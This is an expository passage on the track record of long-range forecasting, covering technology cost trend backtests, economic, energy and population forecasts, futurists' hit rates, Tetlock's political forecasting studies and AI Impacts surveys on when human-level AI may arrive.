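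Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on the latest five yearly changes, with lead times of up to 20 years. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. This is probably because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next, so unusually fast years cluster together. The formula fits the errors best if 63 percent of each shock carries over. With that correction and m = 6, the typical error at 74 years is about 39 times the one-year error instead of 29 times, though the corrected formula is only approximate with so little data.

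The direction of the errors is less clear. For lead times above 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had long enough records to test this. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison in which experts and trend models forecast the costs of six energy technologies, and all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

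### Why a factor of 29 is optimistic

Both versions of the formula assume that the process never changes. The forecaster may misestimate the drift, but the true drift stays the same until 2100. Farmer and Lafond note that if the drift varies, squared errors can easily grow faster than τ².

Suppose the drift also takes a small random step each year, one-tenth the size of K. A step in the first year affects all 74 later changes, a step in the second year affects 73, and so on. The extra variance is:

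0.01K² × (74² + 73² + … + 1²) = 1,378K²

This is more than the 987K² from everything in the table above, although the same steps add only 0.01K² to a one-year forecast. The typical error at 74 years rises to about 45 times the one-year error, but a backtest at short lead times would hardly detect these steps.

A sudden change in the rate can matter even more. If yearly gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index varied by 3 points around their average, the simple formula would give a typical error of about 94 points in 2100. But the index's pace may already have changed once, in April 2024, and using the newer slope instead of the older one moves the 2100 forecast by about 590 points.

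Real technologies have had such breaks too. Farmer and Lafond did not remove them from their data, so their measured errors include the effects of breaks. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. That is good evidence for forecasts up to 20 years ahead, but a 74-year forecast leaves more time for a break to occur and for its effects to build up.

### Survivors, failures and milk

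The technologies in these backtests are not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but they used each technology's whole record to make the selection, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would pass.

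Nuclear and solar power show how much this matters. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use two years later, on a satellite. Nuclear electricity has since generally become two or three times more expensive, while solar modules were about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013. An enthusiast in 1960 might have expected both to improve, but only solar is in the final sample.

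Failed technologies are probably also missing from the original data. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, and a product that failed after three years has no such record. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the technologies removed and got similar results, so the findings did not depend on a few unusual series. But this test can't correct for technologies that nobody recorded.

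AI has clearly been improving, so the improving technologies are a fair comparison for the next few years. They are a worse guide to whether AI will still be improving in 2070, because the group excludes any technology that stalled for most of its record.

There is also almost no evidence on forecasts as far ahead as 2100. When Farmer and Lafond lifted their 20-year limit on lead time, their longest forecast reached 73 years and the results barely changed. But every forecast more than 34 years ahead was for the cost of milk in the United States, which had 79 years of data, because none of the other 52 series was longer than 40 years. The cost of milk fell by about 2 percent a year with very little noise, which makes it a poor stand-in for AI.

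### Economic growth over 50 years

Economists have longer records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series of roughly 150 years each, on ten variables such as income per person, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they forecast each series' average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with an interval meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time.

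The table shows how often it did for the median series among variables that plausibly have a stable long-run average, most of which are growth rates.

| What the model assumes about growth | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year varies independently around a fixed average | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| After a shock, growth gradually returns to its average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Growth wanders freely, with no average to return to | 95% | 98% | 100% |

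The first model assumes that growth varies independently each year around a fixed average, so the level of income or prices again follows a random walk with drift. Its 50-year intervals should have contained the outcome about two times in three, but did so about one time in four. They missed so often because the model ignores persistence. Inflation, for example, tends to stay high or low for years, so the highs and lows take much longer to cancel out than the model assumes. For variables with little persistence, such as growth in income per person, the model did about as well as the better ones at 10 years.

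The last model's 50-year intervals, by contrast, were too wide to be much use to a planner. They were typically 24 times as wide as the first model's, so they contained nearly all the actual outcomes.

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably calibrated forecasts are possible up to 25 years ahead, but they found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. The 50-year result is less certain than the number of series suggests, because each series contains only about two non-overlapping 50-year periods, and a world war or depression affects many countries at once. Even so, these forecasters had at least 48 years of data for a 50-year forecast, in units that stayed roughly the same, while someone forecasting AI to 2100 has a few years of data for a longer forecast.

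### American energy use in 2000

The year 2000 was once a popular endpoint for forecasts, as 2100 is now. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared forecasts of total US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 103 exajoules.

| Forecast | Lead time | Exajoules in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 37 years | 141 | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 28 years | 201 | 95% too high |
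| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 25 years | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 21 years | 168 | 63% too high |

Almost every forecast of energy use in a large government review from the 1970s was also too high. Energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades, and forecasters assumed that it would continue to. Then the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 led Americans to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped keeping pace with the economy. Dupree and West expected energy use to grow by 3.6 percent a year, about the same as in the previous two decades, but it grew by about 1.2 percent.

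Better inputs would not have made these forecasts accurate. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but their forecast of energy use was still more than 60 percent too high. Their model relied on the past relationship between prices and energy use, which had since changed.

The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors canceled. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and more slowly after the oil shocks. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1980 would have had good reason to trust it for 2000, but its figure for that year was 37 percent too high.

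Amory Lovins, who argued in 1976 for a low-energy future, came very close to the actual figure for total energy use in 2000. But his scenario had energy use falling by then and no nuclear power, while actual use was rising by 1.7 percent a year and nuclear plants supplied about 8 percent of it. Someone who forecasts "level 10 in 2100" could likewise be right about the level but wrong about how AI reaches it.

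One of these forecasts used a fixed scale. Chauncey Starr, an energy analyst, noticed that the share of US energy used to make electricity had long grown by 2.6 percent a year. He extended that trend to forecast a share of 50 percent in 2000, but the actual share was 33 percent. Craig and colleagues point out that Starr never considered where the trend would have to stop, although a share can't exceed 100 percent. The trend would have reached that limit in about 2027.

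### World population

Population forecasts have done much better. The longest projection of world population examined in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) was off by about 4 percent after 40 years. Von Foerster's population curve, also 40 years out, was 13 percent too high for 2000.

The difference comes partly from method. Demographers usually divide the population by age and apply birth and death rates to each group, rather than fitting a curve to the total. Most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, so much of the answer is known in advance. The National Research Council finds that uncertainty compounds very little for the first 25 years, roughly one generation. After that, the babies whose number was uncertain start having children of their own. Some demographers would not forecast beyond about 30 years.

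The 4 percent figure makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were. Our World in Data compared United Nations projections since 1968 with what happened and found that short- and medium-term totals were often close but could hide errors for individual countries and regions, because an overestimate for one country can cancel an underestimate for another. Projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 percent.

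Population forecasts for 2100 still disagree widely. Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections* gives two research groups' main forecasts as 9.88 billion and 8.8 billion people. They differ by more than a billion, even though people can be counted and population data are far better than the data on AI.

### What made some quantities predictable

Craig and colleagues use four conditions from Hodges and Dewar that must hold for a model's predictions to deserve high confidence. What the model describes must be observable, its structure must stay constant both over time and when conditions outside the model change, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, while long-range energy use fails both constancy conditions. AI capability fails those too, and it does poorly on the other two because researchers can observe test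 scores but not capability itself, and they have only a few years of scores.

These conditions are strict, and world population doesn't fully meet them either. Population is easier to forecast mainly because it turns over slowly. A person born today may well be alive in 2100, but a leading AI model usually loses its lead within months. The slowest-changing part of AI is its infrastructure. A large data center takes about two years to build, so forecasters can learn something about computing power two years ahead from construction sites, compared with a generation ahead for population.

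Physical limits also help forecasters. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. A typical plant already turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so Farmer and Lafond were fairly confident that even a very large gain in efficiency would only halve the fuel needed. Solar modules take about seven and a half years to halve in cost.

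Limits on demand can work in the same way. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, and few would buy a second system. The state's energy commission correctly reasoned that growth in electricity use would slow. The top of a ten-level AI scale is not a real limit of this kind, and nobody knows of a limit on what AI can learn to do with a given amount of computing power.

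Extrapolation works better when the unit of measurement stays the same, and of the conditions for extrapolating well, AI meets this one least well. A kilowatt-hour in 1960 is the same as one today, but AI benchmarks often last only a few years before models reach the top scores and researchers replace them. Studies of past technologies also had trouble with this, since a modern television is much better than an early one but both count as one television. Still, Nagy and colleagues could use the cost in dollars of a product that kept the same basic function.

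The closest AI equivalent to the technology data is the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which Roodman found has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This price measures the cost per unit of roughly constant performance, and a forecaster could backtest it in the same way. Extrapolating it would help predict how cheap today's abilities will become, but not which new abilities will appear.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with yearly noise of around 10 percent for one that improves by 10 percent a year and around 40 percent for one that improves by 50 percent. The fastest-improving technology in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year. AI prices have been falling much faster than that, so errors in forecasting them may well be larger too.

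## How accurate people's long-range forecasts have been

A trend line uses only the past values of whatever it forecasts. People can also consider causes, plans and politics, so their long-range forecasts might be more accurate than a trend line, or less accurate if they give that knowledge too much weight. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, whose staff wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts in their own work. He mainly found that past forecasting exercises are hard to learn from.

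### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how reliable. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which came true in 1997 if outplaying people at chess is enough, but not if the machine has to be good at more than one thing. Other forecasts were more precise, such as one from 1980 that put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 percent above the actual figure.

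Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to score this prediction found two sources of city populations, but neither had figures for 2000, so they had to guess from other years.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities. In a story Muehlhauser repeats, President Kennedy's military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

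Without a baseline, a high score may show only that the questions were easy. For example, anyone could have predicted in 2009 that the world's population would be above 5 billion in 2019. Muehlhauser also found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent studies later checked the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Even when one method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why, or whether it would work on different questions.

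Open Philanthropy paid for a new study that scored at least 400 long-range forecasts, but the results were also hard to interpret. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, a forecaster expected 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5 percent, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

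### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a well-known list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?") to "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true). About 45 percent received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2017).

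The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap missile defense. Three of the four best concern computing or communication. Albright advises forecasters to look for trends like these, where falling costs bring in more people, whose contributions keep the trend going. AI fits that description today, but the advice works only if the trend lasts.

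Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible case could be made for the great likelihood of each of their 100 items, and that they would probably accept that case for 90 to 95 percent of them. They did not give each item a probability, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 83 percent, so items on the main list should be more likely than that. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, with probabilities as low as 65 percent.

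If they gave every item the same probability, p, and 45 percent came true, their average Brier score would be (p − 0.45)² + 0.2475:

| Probability given to each innovation | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 83% | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Under every interpretation, Kahn and Wiener did worse than someone who gave all 100 forecasts a 50 percent chance. They were overconfident, but their list may still have been useful. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45 right out of 100 was better than an informed reader of the time could have managed.

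### Three science fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, makes the same distinction between overconfidence and a lack of foresight. He was responding to people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because they think nobody can predict the distant future. To avoid picking people who were famous for being right, he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and looked only at predictions they made outside their fiction.

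In about eight weeks, the consultancy Arb Research gathered about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, searched it for predictions about technology and graded them. The table shows predictions with lead times of 30 years or more. Karnofsky's hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column counts as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
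|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. On the difficult predictions, again leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein wrote in one place that the common cold would be conquered and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

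Karnofsky rates Asimov's predictions as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as bad, and calls the group's record "mediocre" but not "hopeless." He admits there is no clear benchmark for judging such a record and asks readers to look at the predictions themselves. The evidence supports his modest claim that thoughtful people sometimes foresee specific, surprising things decades ahead.

Arb's study provides much less evidence about dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average lead time of the same writer's dated predictions. Of the 458 predictions in the table, only 25 were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. An AI forecast for 2100 belongs in this small group because it is mostly a claim about timing.

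### One futurist at 86 percent and at 7 percent

Other well-known futurists do far worse under stricter grading, which counts a prediction as right only if it came true as written. Among those on Wikipedia's list of notable futurists whose predictions are old and clear enough to grade, Patrick Dixon scores 10 percent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent (4 right out of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86 percent.

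Karnofsky cites two gradings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and the results fall between these extremes. The predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52 percent were flatly false. Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than at 10, although the two sets of predictions may also differ in difficulty.

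The results also depend on how the graders' votes are combined. Volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and about 12 percent of all their votes were for "true." But only 3 of the 105 predictions, or about 3 percent, had an average rating closer to "true" than to "weakly true." Averaging makes extreme results rare because they require near-unanimity, yet 32 predictions still averaged closest to "false." Kurzweil's record for 2019 therefore looks poor by either method.

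Karnofsky's verdict differs from the harsher one partly because the graders looked at different people. Unlike the science fiction writers, who were famous for their stories, professional futurists become famous for their predictions, and bold predictions probably attract more readers than cautious ones. Strict grading would lower the writers' scores too, but probably not to single digits.

Graders also disagree about what a forecast means. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that people would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay. The first person reached orbit 12 years after Heinlein wrote, so the grade depends on whether "space travel" means that people travel in space at all or that ordinary people can buy a ticket.

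A forecaster's accuracy rate can depend more on the difficulty of the questions than on skill. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. This shows good judgment, but a forecaster who always bets against big changes will never predict one. Karnofsky mentions two more collections of old forecasts, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent. Without knowing how hard the questions were, nobody can tell which group forecast better.

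### Political experts up to five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. In a study that ran for about 20 years and led to the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts about the future of some 60 countries. Each expert answered questions about two countries in their own field and two outside it. The questions included who would hold power, whether growth would speed up and whether defense spending would rise. Most had three possible answers, such as "rise," "fall" and "stay about the same," and the experts gave a probability for each.

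The fixed answers gave Tetlock a baseline, since a chimpanzee throwing darts would pick the right one of three a third of the time. Open Philanthropy reprints his scores for short forecasts of one or two years and for longer ones, mostly of three to five years. Converted into percentages with his own rule of thumb, they come to roughly this:

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
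|---|---|---|
| Experts, short | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, longer | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, longer | 14 points | 13% |

Experts did barely better than educated people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation of past frequencies. But the study did not find that experts do no better than random guessing, though popular accounts often say it did.

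Accuracy also fell less at longer range than the study's reputation suggests. In the table, the share of variation that experts predicted was low to begin with and fell only from 16 to 13 percent. Tetlock later wrote that expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out," and that nobody had shown an ability to predict political or economic events ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. Almost none of his ten-year questions had come due by 2005, so the study could not test his pessimism about longer forecasts.

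Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, identified "superforecasters," people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Most of its questions closed within six months. On one measure of accuracy, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better at that point, and about as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this result is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but a year is a very short lead time for extrapolating to decades.

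### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts over much longer periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored these forecasts after the last 25-year questions came due in 2022. The paper provides the best available evidence on long-range forecasts with stated probabilities.

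Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For periods of 5, 10 and 25 years, they gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. The researchers chose things that change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" would always be right. They also left out easy cases, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

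Three countries on the nuclear list tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The forecasters answered questions about some of these countries in both forecasting years, so the tests count as 5 changes in 42 questions. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "actual frequency" baseline gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of cases that did change. No forecaster could have used it, because it requires knowing in advance how often change would happen.

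| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

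Specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons had about half the error of the actual-frequency baseline. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. At five years, nobody did better than a forecast of "no change," because only one country on the list had changed status by then.

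Specialists were no more accurate than other forecasters on borders. The forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) add a measure that is easier to compare across topics. It is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that did not, so guessing would score 50 percent. As the forecast range increased from 5 to 25 years, nuclear specialists' scores fell from 98 to 97 percent and non-specialists' from 93 to 89 percent. On borders, the score fell from 86 to 75 percent. All of these scores were well above chance, but how quickly they fell depended heavily on the subject.

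One explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that causes work more regularly in some fields than in others. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what to look for, whereas borders move for many local reasons. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

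Specialists' knowledge also helped them judge which countries would not build a bomb. They gave Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each a 1 to 5 percent chance of building one within 25 years, about half or less of what non-specialists gave them. In 1963, Kennedy had projected a world with 25 or more nuclear powers, but sixty years later there were nine.

Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. More complex methods of combining forecasts beat the simple average at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly ahead at 25. Complex methods should do better when forecasters disagree because each knows something different, since a simple average wastes some of that knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at 25 years most of the disagreement is noise, which averaging removes.

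The study is small, and its authors list most of its weaknesses. Participants had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of 10 percent. Sixty-five percent of their answers were zero. The evidence that anyone can spot a future nuclear power 25 years ahead comes from three countries. A different history could also have changed the scores. Specialists gave Iran a 52 percent chance of building a bomb, and it came close. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built one, and then as if Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had as well. The specialists kept an advantage in both cases, though a smaller one in the second.

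These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had doubted. They apply poorly to AI, because the researchers chose questions on which less than a quarter of the cases would change in 25 years. By contrast, the AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to nearly full marks in about six months.

### Early dates for human-level AI

Most early forecasts about AI gave confident dates that passed without the predicted result. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, about four times as long. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1968, but none did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in 2026 is important enough, but Claude worked on it with a mathematician rather than alone.

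Simon went further in 1965 and predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. AI still can't do most physical jobs. The chess prediction had a clear test and was right that computers would win, but they took four times as long as predicted. Concluding from the missed deadline that computers would never win would have been a worse mistake.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often chose a date 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates as a group resembled those of non-experts and those of older predictions that had already failed.

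If people predict the same lead time decade after decade, their dates probably reflect what feels like a reasonable wait more than evidence about AI. A lead time of 15 to 25 years is short enough to interest an audience and long enough that few people will check the prediction. The database may also exaggerate the pattern, because someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has less reason to publish a date.

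But the pattern can't show that any particular date is wrong. Someone who gave the standard answer of "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting human-level AI between 2027 and 2037. That range overlaps with the current forecasts of people who study AI progress closely, such as Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the people who gave the standard answer in 2012 will have been correct, although the same answer had been wrong for decades and they may have had no better reason for giving it.

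### From 25 years to 74

A 74-year forecast coming due today would have been made in 1952, before the term "artificial intelligence" was coined. None of the collections above contains a scored forecast with a stated probability for more than 25 years ahead. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and some of the science fiction writers' predictions reached 50 years or more, but they gave no probabilities for individual predictions. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, calls even Tetlock's results a test of "medium-term" accuracy.

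Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy over longer periods by fitting a curve to the growth in error from 5 to 25 years and extending it to 100. For questions about borders, the projected error reaches 0.25, the score for always answering "50 percent," just after 50 years. For questions about nuclear weapons, specialists' projected error is still below 0.25 at 100 years.

The comparison with 50 percent is fairer for borders than for nuclear weapons. If borders keep changing at the rate of 9 in 40 every 25 years, about 53 percent will have changed after 75 years, so answering 50 percent is close to the best someone without special knowledge could do. The projection implies that border forecasters lose all their skill well before then. For nuclear weapons, the same calculation gives 32 percent and a baseline score of about 0.22, so a score of 0.25 would show no skill. In both cases the projection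 extrapolates from only three lead times, which carries the same risks as extending a trend in AI.

Some of the 1997 forecasts are still open. The participants estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and the last of these periods ends in 2097.

| Average forecast of nuclear war | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
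| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record so far. The two groups' average forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same, so giving the specialists more weight because of that record would barely change the combined forecast for those years.

Specialists were at least more consistent. They gave an 11 percent chance over 25 years, which at a steady risk implies 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37 percent, over 100 years, close to their answer of 40 percent. Everyone else gave 18 percent over 25 years, which implies 55 percent over 100, well above their answer of 42 percent. On the other questions too, most people who saw a real risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Someone who makes this mistake will be further off at 74 years than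 at 25.

Long forecasts may also depend more on a person's general outlook than short ones do. Participants who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and the correlation grew from 0.55 for the 10-year forecast to 0.77 for the 100-year one. The increase could be partly due to chance, because there were only 34 participants and they answered in steps of 10 percent. But we would also expect it if people run out of specific evidence after a few decades and rely instead on their view of how the world works.

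A single event could also erase the specialists' lead. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the others on these questions, 0.85 against 0.73, because they had given it a lower probability. The full set of forecasts cannot be scored until 2097, and the forecasts for 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 cannot be scored until three years after that.

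## What experts and forecasters say about AI by 2100

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but we can compare such forecasts with one another and check the same people's predictions for nearer dates. The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at top AI conferences and in top journals, asking almost the same questions each time.

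### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks two questions about human-level AI, one about every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and one about every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). For both, it asks respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption," so they estimate when such machines could exist, whether or not anyone uses them.

The table shows the year in which the respondents to the first three surveys, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance.

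| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, note that the 2023 survey came after an eventful year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For that survey, they also invited authors from six venues instead of two, but this did not seem to affect the answers much.

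AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." Because of the delay, Sarma and colleagues were still using dates from the 2023 survey in April 2026. They report that prediction markets and models based on computing power already pointed to the 2030s.

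AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and 15 percent did. It paid participants and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. Its *FAQ* still reports some small biases. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84 percent as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

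A bigger limitation is that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and treats them as rough estimates.

To get one date from thousands of answers, Grace and colleagues collect three year-and-probability pairs from each respondent and fit a smooth curve to each set. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50 percent, which may not be a date that a typical researcher would give. For example, if half the respondents gave a 95 percent chance by 2047 and the other half gave 5 percent, the published date would be 2047.

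### Why two similar questions gave 2047 and 2116

The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in the earlier surveys too. These dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would probably leave no occupation to humans. HLMI should imply FAOL, or come shortly before it. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should not differ much in their views about AI.

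The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts gave half the respondents a probability and asked for the number of years, and did the reverse for the other half. The table shows the median raw answers from 2023.

| What AI Impacts asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
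| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The 2047 date for HLMI combines answers to two forms of the same question. Respondents asked for a year gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years. Those asked for a probability gave it only 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues get 17 years (2040) from the first group and 34 years (2057) from the second. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

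Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the larger gap between HLMI and FAOL either, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption." This difference in wording probably explains little of the gap. To account alone for the drop from a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 40 years to a 10 percent chance of FAOL within 50 years, the possibility of disruption would have to remove at least four-fifths of the probability.

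The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date for all occupations than someone who thinks about "every task" in the abstract.

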